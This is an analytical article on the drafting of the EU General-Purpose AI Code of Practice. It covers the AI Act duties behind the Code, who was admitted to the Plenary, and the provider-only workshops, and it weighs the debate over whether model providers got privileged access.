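# Unequal stakeholder access in the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

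## The Code of Practice and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, in a process organised by the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, including AI companies, civil society organisations, copyright owners and academics, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. All of them could attend online meetings and send written comments, but the companies that develop the models also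 had separate workshops with the experts. Much of the argument about the drafting concerns this difference in access.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

A model provider is a company or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the consolidated text of the law, lists four duties for every model provider:

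- Keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give information to downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own legal duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider has to identify and respect "reservations of rights", the notices by which rightsholders (authors, publishers and other copyright owners) refuse to let others mine their works for data.
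- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the document that opened the drafting, these providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A provider can try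 to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. Its annexes list what the documentation must contain, but the articles leave open how a provider should detect a reservation of rights on a website, which risks it must test for, and how much cybersecurity is adequate. In EU product law, technical standards usually settle such questions. A company that follows a European harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies. No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models was ready when the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until one is published.

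### What the Code does in law

Signing the Code is optional. Providers that sign can cite their adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but it has practical value. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says they benefit from "increased trust".

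A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It has to report its measures to the AI Office, and the Commission expects it to explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider can also sign only part of the Code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and must therefore demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

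Under the law as it stood in 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, had to assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the Board found it adequate on 1 August 2025, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert.

At that time, the Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under member state scrutiny. Approval would give the code "general validity within the Union", but the Act did not specify what that would mean for a company that had not signed. Anyone commenting on a draft in 2024 or 2025 therefore had reason to think that the text might one day apply to companies that had not signed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since removed this step, and the Commission now makes the assessment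 itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged it inadequate, the European Commission could write common rules itself. In its questions and answers on the final text, the Commission said it would enforce the duties themselves with fines from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

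Taking part in the drafting was therefore valuable. For a model provider, one sentence in a draft could mean another round of testing before a release. For a rightsholder, it could determine which kinds of opt-out notice a provider commits to respect. For a civil society organisation, it could determine whether a particular harm is among the risks that providers must assess.

The groups also differed in what they could do if they disliked the Code. Providers could decline to sign it, and the AI Office's plan included a closing meeting at which they could say whether they expected to use it. Civil society organisations and rightsholders did not have that option, and outside the drafting they could only press their case with the Commission, the member states or the European Parliament. Because providers had this leverage whether or not they met the drafters separately, a change in their favour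 does not by itself show that the workshops caused it.

### Who may take part under Article 56

Under Article 56(3) of the EU AI Act, the AI Office "may invite" all model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Academia, industry, civil society organisations and other stakeholders, such as independent experts and downstream providers, "may support the process".

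Very little of this is compulsory. The AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes, but paragraph 3 does not oblige it to invite anyone, including model providers. Nor does the paragraph give civil society organisations a right to a seat, a meeting with the drafters or an answer to their comments. Paragraph 4 uses stronger language about the codes' content. The AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes take due account of the "needs and interests of all interested parties", including people affected by the technology. This obliges them only to aim at a result, and it leaves the method to the AI Office.

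Still, the two verbs differ, and the natural reading is that they create two tiers, since taking part in drawing up a text is more than supporting a process. The first tier consists of the companies that will bear the duties, and the authorities. Everyone else is in the second, including "industry" and downstream providers as well as civil society, so the division is not between business and the public interest. The Act's preamble, which helps with interpretation but does not bind, supports this reading. The European Commission's *Recital 116* page mentions inviting providers to participate, while the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with" civil society organisations and experts. It also gives a reason for hearing outsiders, which is that codes should take into account "a diverse set of perspectives".

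It would be a mistake to read too much into the difference between "participate" and "support", though. Paragraph 3 does not limit how much support other groups may give, or stop the AI Office from offering them the same meetings it offers providers. The AI Office itself did not keep to the hierarchy. Its call invited both providers and other stakeholders to "participate" in drawing up the Code, a word the Act reserves for providers and authorities. Independent experts, whom the Act lists among the supporters, ended up writing the Code, so "support" can hardly rule out meetings.

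The European AI Office justified the provider workshops by describing providers as the "main addressees of the Code following Article 56". This description is fair, because only providers have these duties and only they can sign, but Article 56 does not mention workshops. Its wording allowed the AI Office to hold both the workshops and the large meetings open to all admitted participants, but required neither. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from March 2025, argues more broadly that ambiguities in these provisions leave the AI Office substantial discretion. A critic of unequal access would therefore struggle to show a breach of paragraph 3 from the text alone. The better arguments are that the AI Office used its discretion badly, or that the finished Code neglects interests that paragraph 4 protects.

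### The Chairs, the working groups and the chapters

The AI Act contains no rules on who should write a code, so the AI Office set them in its call. The admitted participants formed a Plenary, which met online and split into four working groups. Each participant could join as many groups as it liked. The AI Office decided who was eligible and appointed thirteen experts to lead the groups as chairs or vice-chairs (together, "the Chairs"). The Chairs were unpaid volunteers. The selection criteria were expertise, the ability to run such a process, and independence, which meant having no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Candidates had to declare any interests related to the Code.

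The Chairs' main task was to "synthesise" participants' submissions into successive drafts. Participants were asked to look for common ground, and the call referred to reaching consensus but did not provide for a vote. The final Code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. This left the Chairs considerable room to decide whose comments to follow.

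IEU Monitoring (2024), an EU news service, reprinted the Commission's announcement of the appointments:

| Working group | Topics | Chairs and vice-chairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert (co-chairs), Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | List of systemic risks, model evaluation, adversarial testing | Matthias Samwald (chair), Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
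| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Safeguards, cybersecurity | Yoshua Bengio (chair), Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Company policies and procedures, incident reporting | Marietje Schaake (chair), Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Most of them came from AI research or AI governance. Bengio is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of deep learning, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. Peukert and Castets-Renard, who handled copyright, are law professors. Zacherl had worked at the AI company DeepMind, and both Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute.

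The first working group dealt with duties that apply to all model providers, and the other three dealt mainly with duties that apply to the few providers of the most advanced models. The finished Code follows that division. The Transparency and Copyright chapters address the duties in Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter addresses those in Article 55 and covers the topics of the other three groups. The European Commission describes the chapters as "separately authored". Together they contain twelve commitments.

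The Chairs had little control over the summary of training content, because the AI Office developed the template itself. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that codes should cover, and the first working group had it on its agenda. According to the European Commission, the AI Office showed participants its preliminary ideas and took written feedback until 31 January 2025. The summary was important to rightsholders who want to know whether a company trained on their works.

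The AI Office designed the drafting process, chose the Chairs, admitted the participants, and afterwards helped to judge whether the Code was adequate. It also supervises the companies that the Code is for. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate body. The AI Board had a smaller part in the drafting. It received briefings, and one of its subgroups met the Chairs. The Board then took part in the final assessment.

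### Timeline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set 2 May 2025 as the latest date for the Code, which left nine months to prepare it. The AI Office opened its call two days before the Act entered into force, together with a public consultation whose answers were to form the basis of the first draft. It received almost 430 submissions. The dates of the first two drafts come from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

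| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office publishes the call for participants and opens the consultation |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off meeting of the Plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board find the Code adequate |
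| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers begin to apply |

The second draft came five weeks after the first, but the final text came four months after the third. The Code appeared almost ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

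## Who was admitted, June to September 2024

The open call of 30 July 2024 came after several weeks of dispute over a narrower plan. Press reports from early that summer described a process run by consultants, in which model providers would help write the Code from the start and everyone else would have a smaller role.

### The first plan

Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission’s rush to build codes of practice* reported that providers would be "in the driver's seat" when drafting codes they could later use to show compliance. *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' summary of a podcast with the tech editor Eliza Gkritsi, mentions reports that the Commission would hand the drafting to the industry and a consulting firm that had yet to be named, and says that civil society groups feared self-regulation. On 2 July, Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *EU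 AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that the consultants would have a more limited role, managing the drafting process and supporting the AI Office.

These accounts agree that contractors would be involved, but they do not establish who would write the text, since contractors could manage the drafting without writing the text themselves. They also do not show that the Commission meant to exclude civil society entirely. According to Publyon's *EU Digital Policy Update*, a consultancy newsletter from July 2024, Euractiv had reported that the AI Office planned to give civil society organisations a consultation role.

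A group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) objected by letter in early July. Publyon names two signatories, Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, and Axel Voss, who had followed the law for the centre-right group. The letter was unpublished, but ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) quotes from it. The MEPs were concerned that the Commission would "initially involve only interested providers", who could then "define concrete practices on their own terms". They wrote that letting dominant companies shape the process "in an isolated way" would produce a short-sighted code with less influence abroad. They wanted companies, civil society and academics involved together. In the passages ANSA quotes, they did not ask the Commission to exclude providers or to give every group identical access.

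Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024) reported the reply on 11 July in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*, writing that the call would address providers, civil society organisations, academia, industry and copyright holders.

It is hard to say how much the letter changed. The word "initially" suggests that other groups would have joined later anyway. Compared with the plan the MEPs described, those groups gained a place from the beginning. The final design also put independent experts in charge of the text, which removed the most controversial part of what the press had reported.

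Two parts of the early plan survived in some form. Providers kept a separate channel to the drafters, and the AI Office hired consultants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, identifies the consultants as a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Insiders told the investigators that the consortium managed relations with participants, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. It therefore handled some of the material that the Chairs worked from, though it apparently did not write the Code. All three members of the consortium had ties to model providers. Microsoft, for example, had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant.

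### The conditions for everyone

Applicants had 26 days, from 30 July to 18:00 on Sunday 25 August. In that time, an organisation had to hear about the call, decide whether it could spare someone for nine months, and collect documents proving it qualified. August is the main holiday month in Brussels and much of Europe. The timing favoured organisations that already followed the AI Act closely, including the large AI companies as well as established digital-rights groups and trade associations.

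Industry had trouble with the summer timetable too. Euronews (2024) reported an industry request for at least two more weeks to answer the consultation that ran alongside the call. The AI Office moved the consultation deadline from 10 to 18 September. By 6 September, however, it was already checking applications to join the Plenary. The AI Office had reason to hurry because the law required a finished Code by 2 May 2025.

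Organisations, whether companies or charities, also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of bodies that try to influence its policies. Most organisations that regularly lobby in Brussels were already in it, but a national writers' union or a small charity might have had to register during the same 26 days. The public could use the register to look up some information about the interests and finances of the organisations taking part. Individuals did not have to register, and under the call, only candidates for chair or vice-chair had to declare their interests. An academic with industry funding could therefore join the Plenary under these rules without disclosing that funding.

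The European AI Office expected members of each working group to follow their group's meetings and comment on successive drafts. Nobody was paid for taking part, but this made little difference to companies' policy staff, whose employers were paying them to be there. Civil society organisations had no travel costs because every meeting was online, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

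### A different test for each group

Applicants had to supply evidence that they qualified, and the AI Office checked it against public information. The qualifications they had to prove depended on their group.

| Applicant | Required link to the EU | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations | Own assessment, with evidence, that they met the legal definition of a provider |
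| Downstream providers and other industry organisations | Existing or planned operations | Legitimate interest in the Code |
| Academics, independent experts and organisations with relevant expertise | None | Expertise in at least one topic of the working groups |
| Civil society, rightsholder and other stakeholder organisations | Establishment or physical presence | Legitimate interest, and representativeness of an affected group |

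Companies judged for themselves whether they were providers under the Act's definition, but they had to back this up, and the AI Office said it would verify every applicant's eligibility. Some form of self-assessment was hard to avoid, because the duties had not yet begun to apply and there was no official list of providers. The test probably excluded few sizeable companies. A start-up still training its first model might have failed it, since the AI Office's example of "planned operations" was a company that had already released a model outside the EU and was taking steps to enter the EU market. Laboratories that built models only for research fell outside the definition, although their staff could apply as academics.

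Other businesses could show a link to the EU through a partnership or commercial agreement there, or through genuine steps towards setting up there. Civil society and rightsholder organisations, however, already needed an establishment or physical presence in the Union. The AI Office reasoned that the AI Act regulates the EU's internal market, so these organisations "are only affected" by the Code if they are present in the Union.

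That assumption is reasonable for a consumer group, whose members use AI products in a particular country, but less so for authors. A Canadian novelist has an interest in how providers of models sold in Europe treat copyrighted books, even if the novelist's union has no office in Brussels. The rule probably excluded many organisations from Africa, Asia and the Americas that had no European branch, while an American software company with European customers could qualify.

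Rightsholders had most reason to complain about the representativeness test. A single company that had built a product on someone else's model could join, but a single publisher, newspaper or record label could not join in its own name as a rightsholder. The AI Office encouraged these rightsholders to coordinate with an organisation that represented them. The need to keep the Plenary manageable does not justify the difference well, because Europe has a huge number of rightsholders but there are also a great many companies that use AI models, and the AI Office did not make those companies apply through associations.

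The effect of this test on civil society is less clear. Many advocacy groups have few members and base their work on expertise or principle, so it is not obvious whom they represent. The AI Office accepted articles of association, membership records, "evidence of representative efforts, or similar", which most established groups could probably provide. An informal group of illustrators or of people harmed by deepfakes would have found this harder, particularly if it had formed recently.

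The expert category was the most open geographically. A researcher in California or Singapore could join based on publications, qualifications or research projects, but had to take part as an individual rather than for an employer. This openness made sense because many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU, as Zenner and Kutterer (2024) pointed out in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, and the AI Office was recruiting its Chairs through the same call. The criteria were harder to meet for people who knew about AI from experience, such as workers who label training data, unless they also had credentials.

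It also created a way around the rules for civil society, because "related organisations with relevant expertise" could apply as experts without having a European office or showing that they represented anyone. A foreign research institute could therefore get in more easily than a foreign authors' union. Admission for non-profit bodies outside Europe may have depended largely on whether they described themselves as experts or as advocates.

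### The case for a separate provider track

Providers that passed the test were the only group to get workshops with the Chairs during each drafting round. The AI Office's reason was that providers are the Code's main addressees. This explains why the drafters needed to hear from providers, but not why they needed to do so separately. Two other arguments for separate workshops, about knowledge and willingness to sign, are stronger.

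Padova and Thess (2024) make both arguments in *The AIA Code of Practice*. They are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini and wrote the paper, dated August 2024, for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies. They point out that the AI Office had existed only since May and had yet to recruit a substantial part of its planned 140 staff, while providers understood their technology in depth. They also warn that providers would rely on their own in-house compliance methods instead of signing the code if the drafting procedure or its result was unattractive.

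In CCIA's paper, Padova and Thess asked for more than the workshops the AI Office had already promised. They read Article 56 as giving providers a stronger position, and wanted that position reflected in both the opportunities for input and "the weight given to the input received". The AI Office's call did not promise to give providers' input more weight. The paper also recommended that providers be closely involved in deciding how detailed each measure should be, and that the Code not interpret EU copyright law.

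In the industry paper, Padova and Thess had doubts about outsourcing important tasks to third parties, who are not directly accountable under the AI Act. They wanted the AI Office to lead the work itself. On this point they were close to the critics of the first plan.

The argument that providers' knowledge justified a separate channel is strong for model evaluation and cybersecurity. Only a handful of companies had trained the largest models and tried to secure them, and a drafter who has never tested a model at that scale could easily ask for something unworkable. The argument is much weaker for copyright. Rightsholders know how they publish their opt-out notices and what they can see of companies' compliance. Downstream providers know what information they lack about the models they buy. A channel justified by technical expertise would have been limited to technical subjects, but the European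 Commission also put transparency and copyright on the programme of the first provider workshop.

Another difficulty is that the companies with the best information have an interest in lighter duties. When a provider tells the Chairs that a test is too expensive or technically impossible, someone else in the room may be able to contradict it. In a workshop for providers only, that person could only be a competitor, who shares the same interest. The AI Office responded by promising minutes of the workshops to the whole Plenary.

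The argument about signing is harder to dismiss. A voluntary code is of little use if no major provider signs it, and it would have been reckless to discover that none would only at the closing meeting, shortly before the duties began to apply. Some early and candid contact with providers made sense. But this argument also fits the critics' fear that the meetings would become a negotiation over what providers would accept in return for signing.

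The Code also protects people who have no duties under it, such as someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made possible, or an author whose books a company used for training. Article 56 requires the AI Office to aim for a code that takes account of affected people. If the Code's large consequences for someone justify special access, these groups have a claim to it as well.

This objection to holding workshops only for providers would have been much weaker if other groups had had their own. The call allowed dedicated workshops on specific topics across all working groups "where a better understanding on specific items should be reached". The practical obstacle was time, since the Chairs were unpaid and had nine months. They could hold a real discussion with a few dozen companies but not with several hundred organisations. But the AI Office had required civil society and rightsholder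 bodies to be representative, so it could have invited a few of them to speak for the rest.

Some observers with no obvious loyalty to the providers thought the arrangement acceptable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that it "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had included civil society, which it was not legally required to do, and had given providers direct access in return. Zenner and Kutterer called the design "a sound governance system", though they expected providers to "still dominate the drafting process" through the extra workshops. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who had signed the July letter. He and Kutterer saw the choice of independent Chairs, who would write the drafts, as the safeguard.

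### Who got in

The European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation in drafting* (2024) puts the number of applications on 6 September at almost 1,000, from "organisations and individuals worldwide". The Commission later described the nearly 1,000 participants at the kick-off meeting as the eligible respondents to the call. These figures are too rounded to calculate a refusal rate, but they allow for dozens of refusals at most. If the rules kept many people out, they did so mostly by discouraging applications.

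Sources give other totals. When it announced the second draft, the European Commission counted "around 1000 stakeholders", including member state representatives and observers, who were not admitted through the same tests. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,400 stakeholders. That figure may be the sum of the Plenary participants and the roughly 430 submissions to the summer consultation, which would count many organisations twice.

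The number of organisations was much smaller. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 and that about 350 of them had no access to the provider workshops. It also says that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees, so that list must have had a little over 30 names. Fewer than one in ten of the organisations were therefore model providers.

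That leaves around 600 participants who were presumably individuals, mainly academics and independent experts. The estimate assumes that each organisation counts once. The AI Office's survey on the first draft gives some support for this, since each organisation had one point of contact and the AI Office discarded responses from anyone else. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that defends the public domain, published the survey with its answers. If the estimate is right, individual experts were the largest group in the Plenary, well ahead of both companies and civil society organisations.

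The European Commission's page on the Code names the participating groups but gives no figures. The best-known breakdown comes from the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a statement on the finished Code, says that "only 11% of participants represented civil society organisations, while nearly half were from industry". The statement gives no source, date or total for these percentages.

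EPD's figures do not come directly from the summer consultation. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies, reported that the consultation's 427 respondents were 32% industry, 25% rightsholders, 16% civil society and 13% academia. The civil society share is higher than EPD's. The industry share is lower than EPD's on its own, but higher, at 57%, if rightsholders are included.

EPD's word "participants" suggests people, but its percentages probably describe organisations. Of 1,000 participants, 11% would be 110 civil society representatives, and nearly half would be close to 500 from industry. The AI Office had approved fewer than 400 organisations of all kinds, so those roughly 600 representatives would be possible only if many organisations sent several people and each was counted. Applied to 400 organisations, the percentages give about 44 from civil society and a little under 200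 from industry, which is plausible. Without the underlying count, the safest reading is that civil society may have made up about a tenth of the organisations. Its share of the whole Plenary would then have been closer to one in twenty, not counting any campaigners who joined as individual experts.

Participants had trouble finding out who else was there. The Commission published a list of professional organisations, but Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

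In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, and Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures support this, although the group calls Google's claim superficial because providers had so much more access. If EPD's figure is roughly right, industry as a whole was still the largest category among the organisations, but its members' interests differed. Downstream providers depend on the documentation that model providers must give them, so they had their own reasons to want some of the Code's duties to be strict.

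## Plenary meetings and provider workshops, September 2024 to March 2025

The Plenary held its first meeting online on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 attendees. The European Commission explained in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that only eligible applicants could attend because the meeting "had a working character". Participants heard how the drafting would proceed, and the AI Office presented early results from the summer consultation.

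Those results already showed where stakeholders would disagree. According to CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, a short account from a civil society project on digital policy, respondents other than providers wanted companies to disclose their data sources, including licensed content and material scraped from the web. Providers were less willing to share information about open datasets. The two sides also differed on strict risk measures such as third-party audits. From then on, the Chairs heard all stakeholders together in the working groups, then heard providers again in meetings that the other side in these disputes could not attend.

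### The working group meetings

The four working groups met online after each of the three drafts. Farrell and Shamir (2024) wrote in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* that an organisation could join several groups but have only one representative in each. In November 2024 one group met each day, and on the Friday the Chairs presented the main points to the full Plenary. In January the first group split its subjects over two days, so there were five meetings in five days.

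*First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the European Office of Cyprus' copy of the official announcement, describes the Commission's plan for the November meetings. The Chairs would report on their progress, and a "balanced set" of those who had asked to speak would make remarks. Everyone else could put questions to the Chairs and give their views "in interactive ways". Afterwards, the Commission reported that participants had given verbal feedback, asked questions, and answered the Chairs' questions in polls.

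Participants who talked to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl described a more restrictive format. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online audience Q&A tool, where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten questions with the most votes, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or submit comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said there was also no chat and attendees could only react to speakers with emojis.

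Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had received the document under discussion. In those cases, organisations had to apply without knowing what they would want to say. A company with a large policy team could apply every time as a precaution and find a speaker later, which is harder for a group with only one person working on the Code.

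The official and critical accounts are compatible. A few selected people spoke, and the AI Office kept the others muted, as the host of a large online event usually does. Open microphones would have been unworkable with hundreds of people connected. The number of participants does not explain the lack of a chat, which would have taken up no speaking time and would have let participants answer each other.

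"Balanced" could also mean several things. The European Commission sorted respondents to its survey on the first draft into eleven categories, including observers and member state representatives. If the AI Office balanced speakers across categories like these, civil society as a whole would have had one or two speakers, as would model providers. This would have given providers a large share of the speakers relative to their numbers. If the AI Office balanced speakers by opinion, someone had to judge beforehand what each applicant was likely to say.

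Most of the detail about muting and Slido comes from unnamed sources in a report by two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying. Van der Geest is the main on-the-record source on the meetings' format. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council confirmed that its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, and the novelist Nina George had spoken to the investigators. It also endorsed the report's conclusion that the process pushed creators and civil society aside. The statement strengthens the sourcing but is not a separate account of the meetings.

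Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, joined the plenary sessions and contributed to all four working groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reported that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations, and praised how far the drafters had taken up feedback at each stage. Partnership on AI also sent written comments on several drafts, which may have mattered more than anything it could do in a meeting. Its satisfaction does not contradict Article 19's description, because an organisation can be happy with the text even if it spent the meetings on mute.

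The voting system probably influenced which subjects were discussed. If 300 people had attended a working group meeting (an illustrative figure) and each had submitted one question, the Chairs would have answered the top ten, or one in thirty. A precise question about one sub-measure, even one that exposed a real flaw in the draft, was less likely to reach the top ten than a question that many people understood and cared about. Model providers would also have struggled to get their questions into the top ten, because they were a small minority in every vote.

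Participants submitted their questions in advance, so they also could not follow up. If a Chair answered that a measure was covered elsewhere in the draft, the person who had asked could not dispute this. The Chairs also polled participants, but a poll shows how many people prefer an option, not why.

### The missing participant list

Participants had trouble finding allies to help them win votes. A writers' federation could look up other federations on the Commission's list of organisations and call them, but it could not do the same with academics and independent experts because it did not have the list of individuals that Pfister Fetz had asked for. "If you don't know who is part of the group, you cannot coordinate," she told Corporate Europe Observatory.

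The lack of a chat made this worse, because participants could not write to someone who had asked a good question. The European Commission also kept survey answers confidential, so participants could not find like-minded people by reading them unless an organisation chose to publish its own. Farrell and Shamir noted in October 2024 that the drafting timeline in their public explainer was out of date and that they could not share the new one because it was confidential.

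The AI Office may have had a decent reason to withhold individuals' names, since some academics may not have wanted companies or campaigners to contact them about the Code. But the Office could have asked participants for permission to name them, and listed those who agreed.

Model providers hardly had this problem, because there were only a few dozen of them, they met in the workshops, and many already worked together through trade associations. One of these associations, CCIA, also ran a regular "AI Roundtable". According to CCIA's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), the roundtable's October meeting on the Code brought leading AI companies together with academics, civil society, governments and EU institutions.

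### The provider workshops

The first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, about three weeks after the kick-off and three weeks before the first draft. The agenda in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) lists an opening session on the subjects of all four working groups, followed by one part on systemic risk and another on transparency and copyright.

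The Chairs led the discussion with "guiding questions", some of which could draw on providers' answers to the summer consultation. This was a different kind of exchange from a working group meeting. If a provider had written that a measure was too costly, the Chairs could ask which part was costly and whether a narrower version would help. Hundreds of other organisations had also answered the consultation, and some of their answers must have been just as unclear, but the published plan had no comparable session where the Chairs could question them.

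The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This benefited the drafters, because a company is more likely to admit that its testing is weak, or that it could accept a measure it opposes in public, if nobody will quote it. The rule also prevented outsiders from checking whether a company told the Chairs the same things it told everyone else.

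Corporate Europe Observatory described a list of invitees that included 15 American companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models. The European invitees included the French company Mistral AI and the Finnish company Silo AI. The list shows who was invited, but not who attended or spoke at a given workshop. American companies develop a large share of the leading models, so any workshop for model providers would have included many American companies.

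Sources do not give an exact number of provider workshops. The European Commission called those planned for the week of 24 March 2025 the "fourth provider workshops", which suggests one round before the first draft and one after each of the three drafts. Each round may have had several sessions. After publishing the final Code, the Commission reported a total of 40 workshops for the whole process but did not separate provider workshops from other kinds.

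The calendar shows how the two sets of meetings fitted together. The dates for January and March come from official plans.

| Stage | Working groups | Written comments due | Provider workshops | Summary for the full Plenary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first draft | None | 18 September (consultation) | 23 October | None |
| First draft, 14 November | 18–21 November | 28 November | Before 19 December | 22 November |
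| Second draft, 19 December | 13–17 January | 15 January | Week of 20 January | 27 January |
| Third draft, 11 March | Week of 17 March | 30 March | Week of 24 March | 28 March |

Everyone could write to the AI Office before the first draft, but only providers also had a scheduled discussion with the Chairs about what should be in it. This extra round was well timed. Before a first draft exists, the drafters are still deciding what the document should contain and how to organise it, and later comments mostly deal with choices they have already made. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists the consultation as a basis for the draft, and the longer announcement that the European Office of Cyprus copied also credits contributions from providers "as the addressees".

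In January and March, the provider workshops also took place a week after the working groups. Providers could hear the objections of civil society and rightsholders in the working groups, then respond to them in front of the Chairs at the workshops. The other participants could not hear or answer those responses.

Written comments on the second draft were due on Wednesday 15 January, but the working group did not discuss copyright until Friday 17 January, so rightsholders had to finish their comments before hearing the Chairs explain the copyright section. Providers had the same deadline, but they could raise anything they had missed at a workshop the following week.

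Joint workshops for companies and their critics would have been feasible, at least on some subjects. The European Commission's first workshops for its later code on labelling AI-generated content brought together AI providers, civil society and researchers. For the general-purpose Code, the Chairs announced a plan to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional workshops only with the third draft, in March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

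### The dispute over minutes

In its July 2024 call, the AI Office responded to worries about closed meetings by promising that everyone would be able to read what had happened in them. In October, the European Commission repeated the promise in firmer terms, announcing that all Plenary participants would receive "high-level meeting minutes". On 19 December, eight weeks after the first workshop, it wrote that minutes "were taken and will be shared".

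According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants had still not received any when its report came out at the end of April 2025. By then all four rounds of workshops should have ended, and the last period for written comments had closed.

The Chatham House rule does not justify this, since minutes can summarise arguments without naming the companies that made them. A note that "several providers considered external evaluation of every model impractical before release" would have let an independent evaluator reply with evidence that it was practical. High-level minutes might have been too vague for that, but with even a list of the measures providers had criticised, the other participants would have known which ones to defend.

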